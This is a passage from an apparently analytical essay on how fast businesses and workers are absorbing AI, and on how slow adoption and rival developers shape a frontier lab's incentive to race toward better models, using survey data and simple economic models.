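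Expert systems come closer, because their sellers offered to replace scarce and expensive specialists. Cyc was the most ambitious project of the period. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and even to invent new methods of reasoning. An industry consortium backed the work with more than $500 million. Cyc never achieved its aim, but a private company took it over when the consortium began to fall apart in 1994, and was still adding rules decades later. Belief in a larger prize apparently kept the project alive long after the market for expert systems had gone. But a small company can keep writing rules, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, so an AI developer that lost its investors would find it much harder to continue.

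## How fast is present AI being absorbed, and what holds it back?

Expert systems may have failed because companies couldn't reorganize around them or because the programs weren't good enough. Either problem could also be holding back present AI. People have adopted it very quickly, but most use it for a small part of their work, and so far it has had little effect on measured output. If the main problem is the quality of the models, customers would gain more from a better model than if the main problem is reorganization, and developers would therefore gain more by hurrying to build one.

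### Access and frequency of use

OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users by late October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Many people use both, so adding the figures would count them twice. The figures also include people who asked only one question that week or month.

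A country can build the best AI models without being the one that uses them most. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimates from software usage data that 28.3% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in the second half of 2025, which ranked the United States 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 64.0%.

Official figures for AI use by American businesses are lower than the user counts might suggest. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. In the survey ending November 1, 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the Bureau's results. The share was higher among businesses with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7% over the six surveys to early October, as Willison (2026)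 calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

The question's wording has changed twice. Before November 2025, it covered only AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new term and then rose, so this change probably made little difference.

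Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count workers instead of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI. The share of firms using AI can differ widely from the share of workers at those firms because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. For example, if one firm with 110 workers uses AI and nine firms with 10 workers each don't, then 10% of the firms use AI but 55% of the workers are at a firm that does, and perhaps only half of those workers use it themselves.

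FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. This figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may not be typical.

The numbers get much smaller when surveys ask about hours instead of users:

| What the figure counts in the United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25.0% |
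| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% |
| Workers who used it for work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| Working hours in which people used it | second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saved | second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

The figures for workers and hours come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64, as reported by Allen and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. For a 40-hour week, the last row equals an average saving of 53 minutes per worker, or about two and a quarter hours per worker who used AI that week. Workers estimated their own savings, so these numbers are rough. A February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees found less frequent use. Half used AI at work at least occasionally, but only 28% did so every week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all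 US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

### Depth of use

Most businesses that use AI have fitted it into a few parts of their existing work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers to questions that the Census Bureau added to its business survey from November 2025 to February 2026. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks they already did. In a Gallup survey described in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how they collaborated. Similarly, when American factories first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they kept the shafts that carried power to the machines.

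Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, surveyed 1,106 employed adults for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Of these, 20% said AI now handled at least one task that they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. This is a bigger change than getting help with an email, but the 20% counts anyone who has handed over even one such task.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang*, published in January 2026, tried to measure how much of AI's ability people leave unused. It compared subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan that gives everyone access to the same reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the amount they write is a rough measure of how much computation they do. OpenAI found that power users, at the 95th percentile, used about seven times as much reasoning as the median user. They used almost three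 times as much per message, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, people in the leading countries used three times as much as people in the lagging ones.

These gaps don't show that the typical subscriber is missing six sevenths of the benefit. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't need ten minutes of reasoning, and the heaviest users of almost any service use it several times as much as the median customer. The comparison between countries is also hard to interpret. Pakistan had some of the highest reasoning use per subscriber, yet Microsoft estimates that only 10.3% of its working-age population used AI at all. The likely reason, as OpenAI acknowledges, is that $20 is a lot of money in a poorer country, so the people who pay it tend to be unusually keen. A more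 convincing sign of unused ability is that 19% of active users at companies paying for ChatGPT Enterprise had never tried its data analysis, and 14% had never used reasoning.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its report's conclusions. The report warns that countries may fall behind, then presents OpenAI for Countries, a program that helps governments bring AI into schools, health services and other institutions. Osborne (2026), who heads the program, announced the report and the program's expansion together in *How countries can end the capability overhang*. This doesn't make the usage data wrong, but OpenAI had a reason to describe the gap as large and as something customers could fix by using more of its product.

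The program does show a frontier developer putting effort into absorption. OpenAI offered training, certificates and partnerships with education ministries while it kept releasing more capable models during the same year. It believed there was a large overhang, but evidently did not see that as a reason to wait for customers to catch up. Samuel Insull similarly promoted the use of electricity while expanding supply, giving away electric irons and ordering a bigger turbine.

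### Measured output

Few executives have noticed AI affecting their companies' results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. While 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity at their firms by a useful but modest 1.4% over the next three years.

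An effect of this size might not show up in national statistics. The time American workers report saving with AI rose from 1.6% of working hours in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Turning every saved hour into extra output would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which was at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI could account for a third of a point of that growth, but nobody could separate its effect from other causes. Firms may also be investing in new ways of working that the statistics don't count, as in the productivity J-curve.

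The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3%. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) attributes an upward revision of that figure partly to business investment in the AI build-out. As in the computer boom of the 1990s, making and installing equipment can raise growth before users have learned to do much with it.

Programmers are a good group to check for larger gains, because models write code well and programmers can often test the result at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was apparently not much worse than before. But developers under orders to produce more changes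 might have split their work into smaller pieces, much as employees at MedTech met their quota with pointless queries. A low reversal rate is weaker evidence against this than against careless work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effects from writing code to releasing software to people downloading it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper figure, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

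One possible reason is that people take as long as ever to review code and decide what to build, which would be an organizational obstacle. Another is that AI has done the easy parts of each project and left the hard parts to people, which would suggest that AI still lacks some abilities. Each release may also contain more than it used to. Downloads depend on how much new software people want, which neither a reorganization nor a better model would change much.

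### Employment

The Census questions analyzed by Bonney and colleagues are probably the best recent evidence on jobs, since about 117,000 businesses answered them, though that was only around one in ten of those the Bureau contacted. In the results quoted in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.0% said that AI had reduced their employment in the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and the rest reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI.

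Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into business functions and invested in the operations around it. After accounting for this, they found no such link for firms whose workers only used AI for individual tasks. AI may not have caused the decline, since a company that was already cutting staff might turn to AI to cover the work. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI's effects depend on firms changing how they operate.

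Surveys like this can miss jobs that firms would otherwise have created. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). They attribute the gap to firms not hiring people rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates or excessive hiring just after the pandemic could also explain it. If AI caused much of the gap, absorption has gone further than most executives realize.

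### The case that organizations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's transformative effects will take decades, as electricity's did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* breaks their account into four stages: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and organizations, laws and customs change to make proper use of them. Progress at each stage depends on lessons from the later ones, so a laboratory can't race ahead on its own.

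Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades because engineers have to test each version on real roads before they know what to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much valuable work to be more like driving than chess.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety concerns also slow adoption, and that they should. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had looked accurate in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After that, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool slowly, and regulators may require it to. Another obstacle is that much of what a company knows is tacit, meaning that employees have learned it through experience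 and nobody has written it down, so a model can't learn it from documents.

Some of the survey evidence fits this account well. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work. "Exposure" measures, which rate how far AI could help with each kind of job, explained only about half of the variation in use. If only the models' limits held back use, people with the same tasks and tools should use AI about equally. Yotzov and colleagues found that older firms, and firms with older directors, used AI less. This resembles how owners of steam-era factories put off electrification because the old plant still worked, although older firms may simply be in industries where AI is less useful.

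Money and skills also affect how fast firms adopt AI. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes research on euro area firms that points to a financing problem. Much of an AI investment goes into software and organizational changes, which banks can't easily take as collateral, so firms may have to pay for them themselves.

### The case that the models lack abilities

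Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) that slow diffusion is an excuse for what the models can't do. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and it's hard to tell in advance who will be good. An AI that could do an office worker's job would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company could make copies of one that had already proved itself. Employers pay enormous sums in wages for this work, so they should be willing to pay AI companies enormous sums too. AI revenue was far below that level, and Patel concluded that the models were not yet capable enough. In particular, they didn't learn on the job as a person does over several months.

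In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its researchers' own work. This removed most of the organizational obstacles to using AI, such as regulators and reluctant departments. The researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and none of the models met it on any task.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 82%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also chose their own output over better human work, which would make it risky to let them check their own work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, so they could be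 worth paying for even though they fell short of an employee.

Epoch is one small research organization, and its work is more demanding than much office work. New employees might fail by the same standard in their first week, before learning what their colleagues consider good. But Epoch studies AI for a living and knows how to use it, so bad management elsewhere in the economy can't explain why it could not get work of its usual quality from the best available models.

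South Korea provides some evidence that more people use AI when the models improve. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's best free model once scored 16 on a Korean university entrance exam. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, the largest increase of any country. But the government was promoting AI at the same time, and a craze for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli had brought in millions of new users in April. The models' better Korean probably helped, but we can't tell how much from these figures. They also count only users, so they don't show whether people were getting more work done.

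### Where the two accounts overlap

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the models are already good enough. They argue that benchmarks test what is easy to measure and so exaggerate how useful AI is in real work. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence of whether it could practice law. The 17-point gap in Epoch's test between two models with similar benchmark scores supports their argument, and Patel would presumably agree. They disagree with him mainly about what it will take to close the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the improvements have to come through slow use in the real world, whereas Patel's argument implies that companies would quickly adopt a model with the missing abilities.

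Missing tacit knowledge can be seen as either an organizational problem or a limitation of the model. A model is hard to use in a company that has never written down how it handles difficult customers. One could call this an organizational problem, which the company could fix by writing better instructions. But new employees also lack these instructions, and they learn by watching and making mistakes. A model that could learn this way wouldn't need the company to change.

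The evidence suggests that AI's missing abilities explain much of why companies have not handed it entire jobs. They don't explain well why one person uses AI for individual tasks every day while a colleague with the same work and tools ignores it. Some businesses may have little use for AI at present. JBizNews, citing Census data, reports that nearly 82% of firms with fewer than five employees called AI "not applicable" to them, though this is probably a share of only the firms that weren't using it. Some of these owners will be right, but others may not have looked into it.

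### What each explanation means for the race

If organizations are the main obstacle, AI's users are like the factory owners of 1900. A hospital waiting for regulatory approval, or a company whose managers can't agree on who should check the AI's work, will wait about as long with a new model as with the old one. The developer would then gain more by sending engineers to help its customers than by building a better model, and it would lose less by agreeing to slow AI development.

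If missing abilities are what hold back adoption, every disappointed customer adds to demand for a better model. A company in Epoch's position, which finds that a model does 82% of what it needs, might pay much more for one that does all of it. It may also put off reorganizing until that model arrives.

The pressure to race depends on what developers believe is holding back adoption, and they may be wrong. A developer that blames weak sales on its model's abilities will rush to build the next one, even if its customers would have gained more from training in how to use the current one. Developers could also make the opposite mistake, but they employ many people who specialize in building models, and those people may be quicker to see a problem they know how to solve.

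### How to tell them apart

A company with many similar branches could test the two explanations directly by dividing the branches into four groups. One group would get a newer model and leave its work unchanged, another would keep the old model but redesign jobs around it, a third would do both, and the fourth would do neither. MedTech's branches changed their query quotas at different times, so staggering such changes across branches is practical.

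If sales per employee rose by 10% wherever the new model arrived but hardly at all where only the jobs had changed, that would favor Patel. The opposite result would favor Narayanan and Kapoor. The history of factories suggests that the two changes might instead reinforce each other, with each adding, say, 2% alone but 20% together. A developer would then gain a lot from a better model, but only from customers that could reorganize, and helping them do so would make its next model more valuable.

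The wider economy may provide a rougher, unplanned test. If Patel is right, firms will quickly adopt new models that meet Epoch's standard for employees, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that use will keep rising gradually while organizations adjust. Working hours in which people use AI would be a better measure than the number of businesses using it, because a business is counted after a single query. The share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI rose by only 2.2 percentage points in nearly two years, while the models improved greatly. This is some evidence against the view that only abilities matter, unless the abilities that improved were not the ones employers needed. Hours will become less informative as AI does more work unattended, so the test would also need some measure of finished work.

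## Does a seller gain more from a better product when customers are slow to use the present one?

When a company replaces its product with a better one, it gains what the new product earns and loses what the old one would have kept earning. Slow absorption makes the old product less profitable and may do the same to the new one, so the company's reason to upgrade could become weaker or stronger. AI developers have rivals, but considering a seller with none isolates the effect of slow absorption.

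### Upgrades and co-invention

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992 working paper, published in a journal in 1995) models a general-purpose technology as the work of separate businesses. One company decides how good to make the technology, with higher quality costing more to develop. Firms in many other industries buy it and decide how much to spend on co-invention, such as reorganizing to use it. The central assumption is that each side's investment raises the return to the other's. A better product makes reorganizing more worthwhile, and customers who have reorganized gain more from a better product.

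Suppose a customer's yearly gain equals the product's quality multiplied by how far the customer has reorganized to use it. Raising quality from 10 to 12 is worth 10 a year to a customer at reorganization level 5, but only 2 to a customer at level 1. If the seller can collect half of any gain through its price, it earns 5 more a year from the first customer and 1 more from the second. Slow users therefore weaken the seller's incentive to upgrade, and users have less reason to reorganize if the seller upgrades less.

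Each side also tends to invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its investment but gets only part of the gain. If the upgrade cost the seller 7 a year and the reorganized customer were its only customer, the seller wouldn't upgrade, even though the two together would gain 10. And when one industry reorganizes, it gives the seller a reason to improve the product for every other industry, but nobody pays the first industry for reorganizing.

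A seller might respond by making reorganization easier, as Intel did with its development tools, but it can do only so much from outside the customer's organization. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied computing in large organizations, including their move away from mainframes. They found that complex or unusual uses raised the cost of co-invention, and that software tools on the market could not easily lower it.

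### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that an established seller's invention would replace profits it already earns. If a monopolist earns 10 a year and an invention would raise this to 20, the monopolist gains 10 from inventing it. An outsider with no product of its own could gain up to the full 20 by licensing the same invention to a competitive industry. Arrow called the monopolist's position before the invention a "strong disincentive" to innovate further, and economists now call this disincentive the replacement effect.

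Arrow's model has no absorption lag, but one is easy to add. If customers are so slow that the present product earns only 2 a year, and the new one would still earn 20, the monopolist gains 18 instead of 10 from replacing it. Slow absorption then strengthens the incentive, assuming that customers who were slow to use the old product will be quick to use the new one.

Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found evidence of the replacement effect among makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Established companies were slower than new ones to introduce a new generation of drives, even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. Igami estimated that the established companies' reluctance to take sales from their own older drives explained at least 51% of the delay.

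The effect is probably weaker for AI models. Arrow was writing about cheaper ways to make the same product, whereas an AI developer often keeps selling an older model alongside the new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist that sells both old and new products can have a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer. The monopolist sets both prices, so it can keep the old product from undercutting the new one.

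A developer may also protect few sales by delaying a better model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to AI models. A leading model lost most of its market share within a year, but the developer's own newer models took only about a tenth to a third of that lost share. Rivals' newer models took most of the rest.

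### An example with both effects

Suppose a system will eventually earn its seller a yearly profit of π, but customers take time to absorb it. After t years they have absorbed a fraction 1 − e^(−kt) of the gains, where a higher k means faster absorption, and the seller's yearly profit has reached the same fraction of π. Customers absorb half the gains in about 14 years if k is 0.05, in three and a half years if k is 0.20, and in about eight months if k is 1.

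The seller discounts future profits at a rate r, which is 0.10 here, so profit a year from now counts for about 10% less than profit today. If customers absorbed the system at once, all its future profits would be worth π/r. Waiting for them costs the seller π/(r + k). Subtracting one from the other gives the value of the system when it goes on sale:

Value = πk / [r(r + k)]

Suppose the present system has a full yearly profit of 10 and the next one 20. The present system is worth 100 − 33.3 = 66.7 at k = 0.20 and 100 − 66.7 = 33.3 at k = 0.05. Suppose also that the next system would replace the present one completely, and customers would have to start absorbing it from zero. The table gives the seller's gain from switching, calculated from unrounded values.

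| Absorption of the next system | Gain if the present system has k = 0.20 | Gain if the present system has k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Same k as the present system | 133.3 − 66.7 = 66.7 | 66.7 − 33.3 = 33.3 |
| k = 1 | 181.8 − 66.7 = 115.2 | 181.8 − 33.3 = 148.5 |

If customers are as slow to use the next system as the present one, slow absorption halves the seller's incentive to build the next system, from 66.7 to 33.3, which is the effect Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe. If customers use the next system without that lag, slow absorption of the present one raises the incentive from 115.2 to 148.5, because the seller gives up less by replacing the present system.

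With these numbers, a next system that is only twice as easy to absorb as the present one is enough to cancel the whole effect of slow customers. Slow absorption lowers the value of the present system by 33.3, and it weakens the incentive only if it lowers the value of the next one by more than that. If slow customers absorb the next system at k = 0.10, the gain is 100 − 33.3 = 66.7, the same as when customers absorb both systems at 0.20. At k = 0.10, they would still need seven years to get halfway to absorbing the next system.

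The rate that matters to the seller is how fast its profit arrives, which may be faster than its customers' gains do. A seller that charges by the query could have a high k with a customer like MedTech, even though the customer had absorbed very little.

### Helping customers or building the next system

With the same numbers, raising k from 0.05 to 0.20, perhaps by sending engineers to redesign customers' work, would make the present system worth 33.3 more. Building the next system without helping customers would also add 33.3, if they are equally slow to use it. Doing both would raise the total from 33.3 to 133.3, a gain of 100. Each investment makes the other more valuable, so a seller in this position has good reason to do both.

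A seller has much less reason to help customers use the present system if it expects to replace that system soon with one they will absorb at k = 1. The next system is worth 181.8 to the seller whether or not customers learned to use the present one. Any money spent on redesigning their work would raise the value of a system the seller is about to withdraw. A developer could therefore neglect its customers' difficulties because it expects the next model to make them irrelevant, and it would lose badly if it were wrong.

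### The gain from hurrying

The figures so far compare having the next system with never having it, but racing pressure depends on the value of having it sooner. Suppose the next system is ready and the present one has been on sale for five years. By then, quick customers (k = 0.20) have absorbed 63% of the present system's gains, and slow ones (k = 0.05) only 22%. If customers absorb the next system at the same rate as the present one, launching now instead of in a year is worth 6.4 to the seller with quick customers and 4.1 to the seller with slow ones. If they would absorb the next system at k = 1, launching now is worth 11.0 with quick customers and 15.0 with slow ones. Slow absorption therefore lowers the value of launching sooner in the first case and raises it in the second, as it does the value of having the next system at all.

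Mahajan and Muller (1996) studied a similar decision in *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, using a more detailed model of how products spread. They concluded that a seller should either launch the next generation as soon as it is available or wait until the present one is mature. The choice depends on how fast each generation spreads, profit margins, the discount rate and other factors. When they applied the model to IBM's mainframe computers, it suggested that IBM had launched two successive families, the 360 and the 370, too late. A seller can therefore sometimes gain by launching a new product before the present one has finished spreading.

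### If earlier reorganization carries over

A company that switches to a better model may not have to start over. If it has already decided who checks the AI's work and written down how it handles difficult customers, it could reuse much of this.

Suppose again that the present system has been on sale for five years, and that the next one has the same k but starts at the level of absorption customers have already reached. The seller then gains 87.7 from the switch if customers are quick and 48.1 if they are slow. If customers had to start again, it would gain 45.6 or 18.6. Carrying over past absorption raises the incentive in both cases, but by a larger amount when customers are quick, because they have absorbed more by then. Slow absorption still weakens the incentive, by 45% instead of the 59% when customers start again.

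Buyers on OpenRouter seem to keep much of their existing work when they switch models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment to a new model takes about five and a half weeks, which would hardly be possible if buyers had to rebuild their products each time. But these buyers are mostly software developers, who can change models by editing one line of code, though some still have to test the new model before they rely on it. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and probably move more slowly. Changing the model inside an existing product is also far easier than changing how a hospital or an insurance office works.

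In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg made nearly the opposite assumption about general-purpose technologies. In their model, each new generation needs new investment in complementary inputs, and growth is slow until enough of them exist. This fits a change as large as the switch from steam to electricity, when factories that were well organized around drive shafts had to be laid out again. It fits an ordinary AI model update much less well. General AI could resemble either kind of change.

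The seller can also influence how much carries over, and to whom. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a market in which a company that builds an application on one developer's model learns how to adapt that family of models. Some or all of this knowledge may be useless with a rival's models. If the learning is strong enough, the developer charges a low price at first to encourage use, because customers who have learned more are more likely to stay. The analysis holds the quality of the underlying models fixed, so it doesn't show how fast a developer would improve them. But it implies that a developer has a reason to help customers now, even if it plans to replace the present model soon.

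### If the next system is expensive to develop

A seller will develop the next system only if the gain exceeds the development cost. At a cost of 50, the gains in the table imply that if the system shares the lag, a seller with quick customers builds it for a gain of 66.7, while a seller with slow customers, who would gain 33.3, does not. If customers would absorb it at k = 1, both sellers build it. At a cost of 130, neither would build a system that shares the lag. The seller with slow customers would still build one that avoids the lag, but the seller with quick customers would keep its present product. Slow absorption can therefore stop a project, cause one, or make no difference.

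A finished improvement still costs money to release, because the developer has to test it and prepare to serve it. Zhang and colleagues show that a fixed release cost leads a seller to wait until it has a larger improvement to offer. In their formula, halving the profit from every improvement has the same effect as doubling the release cost. So if slow customers reduce what each improvement earns, the seller should release new versions less often and in bigger steps. This would lengthen the deployment lag but not necessarily slow the underlying research, which advances at a fixed rate in their model.

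The example also assumes that a system keeps earning forever. On OpenRouter, the typical leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, four weeks after launch, a model would have to be earning at a yearly rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost to recover that cost. Their calculation assumes a 60% profit margin and a market growing about as fast as leading developers' revenue.

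Slow absorption is more damaging when products have short lives. If both systems in the example lose a third of their earning power every year, the effect is the same as raising the discount rate from 0.10 to about 0.50. If the two systems share the same lag, the gain from the next system is then 5.7 with quick customers and 1.8 with slow ones, so slow absorption removes about two thirds of the incentive instead of half. If the next system is absorbed at k = 1, the gain is 21.0 with quick customers and 24.8 with slow ones. Almost all the remaining value is in products that customers can use immediately.

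### If slow revenue limits borrowing

A seller may want to build the next system but be unable to pay for it. Arrow gave a reason to expect this with risky inventions. When a project fails, outsiders can't easily tell bad luck from bad decisions, and a company that could pass the whole loss on to others would have less incentive to succeed, so investors don't take on all the risk. Arrow thought the best remedy available within private industry was a large corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue. Japanese chipmakers had roughly this advantage over American ones in the 1980s.

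Suppose the next system costs 50, the present one has been on sale for five years, and lenders will lend up to six times the seller's current yearly profit. With quick customers, the seller has earned 18.4 so far, ignoring interest, and can borrow 37.9, so it has 56.3 available and can pay for the next system. With slow customers, it has earned 5.8 and can borrow 13.3, a total of only 19.1.

Yet if customers would absorb the next system quickly, a seller whose customers are slow to use the present one has more to gain from it than a seller with fast customers, 133.7 against 94.1 before development costs. Slow revenue gives the seller more reason to replace its present system but also leaves it unable to pay for the replacement. Lenders who also expected quick absorption might lend against the next system's future profits, which would make slow revenue from the present one much less of an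 obstacle.

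## What changes when a rival may get there first?

The seller in the last section could keep selling its current system for as long as it liked. An AI developer can't count on that, because a rival's better model may take its customers. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. A strong rival can cut the profit from not investing to almost nothing.

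### If a rival would take the market anyway

This example uses the same two systems as before, with full yearly profits of 10 and 20 and a discount rate of 0.10. It assumes that a rival will launch the next system if the seller doesn't, and that whoever launches it takes the whole market. The seller then loses its old profits whether it builds or holds back, so the replacement effect disappears and the gain from building is the value of the next system. The table compares this case with having no rival, and with a rival that has an even chance of taking the market if the seller holds back.

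| k for the present system | k for the next system | Gain with no rival | Gain if the rival has an even chance | Gain if the rival is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 115.2 | 148.5 | 181.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 148.5 | 165.2 | 181.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 133.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 |

Rivalry increases the gain in every row, but it also weakens one argument about slow customers. A single seller whose customers were slow to use the present system had more reason to build one they could use without a lag, because it had less to give up. When a rival is certain to arrive, the gain from such a system is 181.8 however slowly customers use the present one. If the next system has the same lag, slow customers still halve the gain, from 133.3 to 66.7. So against such a rival, the gain depends on how fast customers would absorb the next system.

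A seller also loses far more by waiting when it has a rival. For the single seller with slow customers and a next system at k = 1, launching now instead of in a year was worth 15.0. If a rival would launch within that year, a seller that waits loses almost all of the 181.8.

These figures assume that the winner keeps the market forever, but leading AI models lose most of their market share within a year. If the next system loses a third of its earning power every year, as in the earlier example, it is worth 26.7 at k = 1, 11.4 at k = 0.20 and 3.6 at k = 0.05. The prize for arriving first is much smaller, but a system that avoids the lag (k = 1) is now worth about seven times as much as one that customers absorb at the old rate (k = 0.05).

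Cozzi's *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* also finds that the replacement effect disappears when many firms compete to do research. A patent holder then knows that its own research won't change how soon its patent becomes obsolete, so it has no reason to hold back. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so one that held back might delay the next model somewhat. And the replacement effect slowed the hard-disk makers that Igami studied even though they had rivals. Most developers probably fall somewhere in the middle column.

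### When both developers would rather wait

Now suppose two developers share the market for the present system equally, and the next system costs each 30 to build. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning the whole market. If only one builds it, the other is left with nothing.

| Customers | Each developer's profit if both build | If both hold back | If it builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
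| Quick (0.20), next system shares the lag | 36.7 | 33.3 | 103.3 |
| Slow (0.05), next system shares the lag | 3.3 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Quick (0.20), next system at k = 1 | 60.9 | 33.3 | 151.8 |
| Slow (0.05), next system at k = 1 | 60.9 | 16.7 | 151.8 |

Only in the second row would both developers do better if both held back. Their customers are slow to adopt AI and the next system wouldn't change that, so the prize barely covers the cost of competing for it. But each developer still earns more by building, whatever the other does. It gets 36.7 instead of 16.7 if its rival holds back, and 3.3 instead of nothing if its rival builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting separately reach a result that is worse for both than if they had cooperated.

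With these numbers, slow absorption can make both developers willing to sign an agreement to slow down without making either willing to slow down first. But if they expect the next system to avoid the lag, slow absorption makes an agreement less attractive, because it reduces the value of the present system they would be left with.

### How much a head start matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning but doesn't necessarily decide the outcome. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The faster the laboratories go, the more likely a catastrophe that would wipe out what all three hope to gain.

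In Gan's main case, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. Each laboratory spends half its computing power on research that makes AI more capable, and the race takes 18 months. If the lead mattered half as much, multiplying the odds by only about 1.6, the laboratories would spend 8% on this research and the race would take 29.4 months. Gan chose the value of a lead so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on this research, so the model can't be used to estimate how much the hope of a prize drives real laboratories, but it does show that their speed could be very sensitive to the value of a lead.

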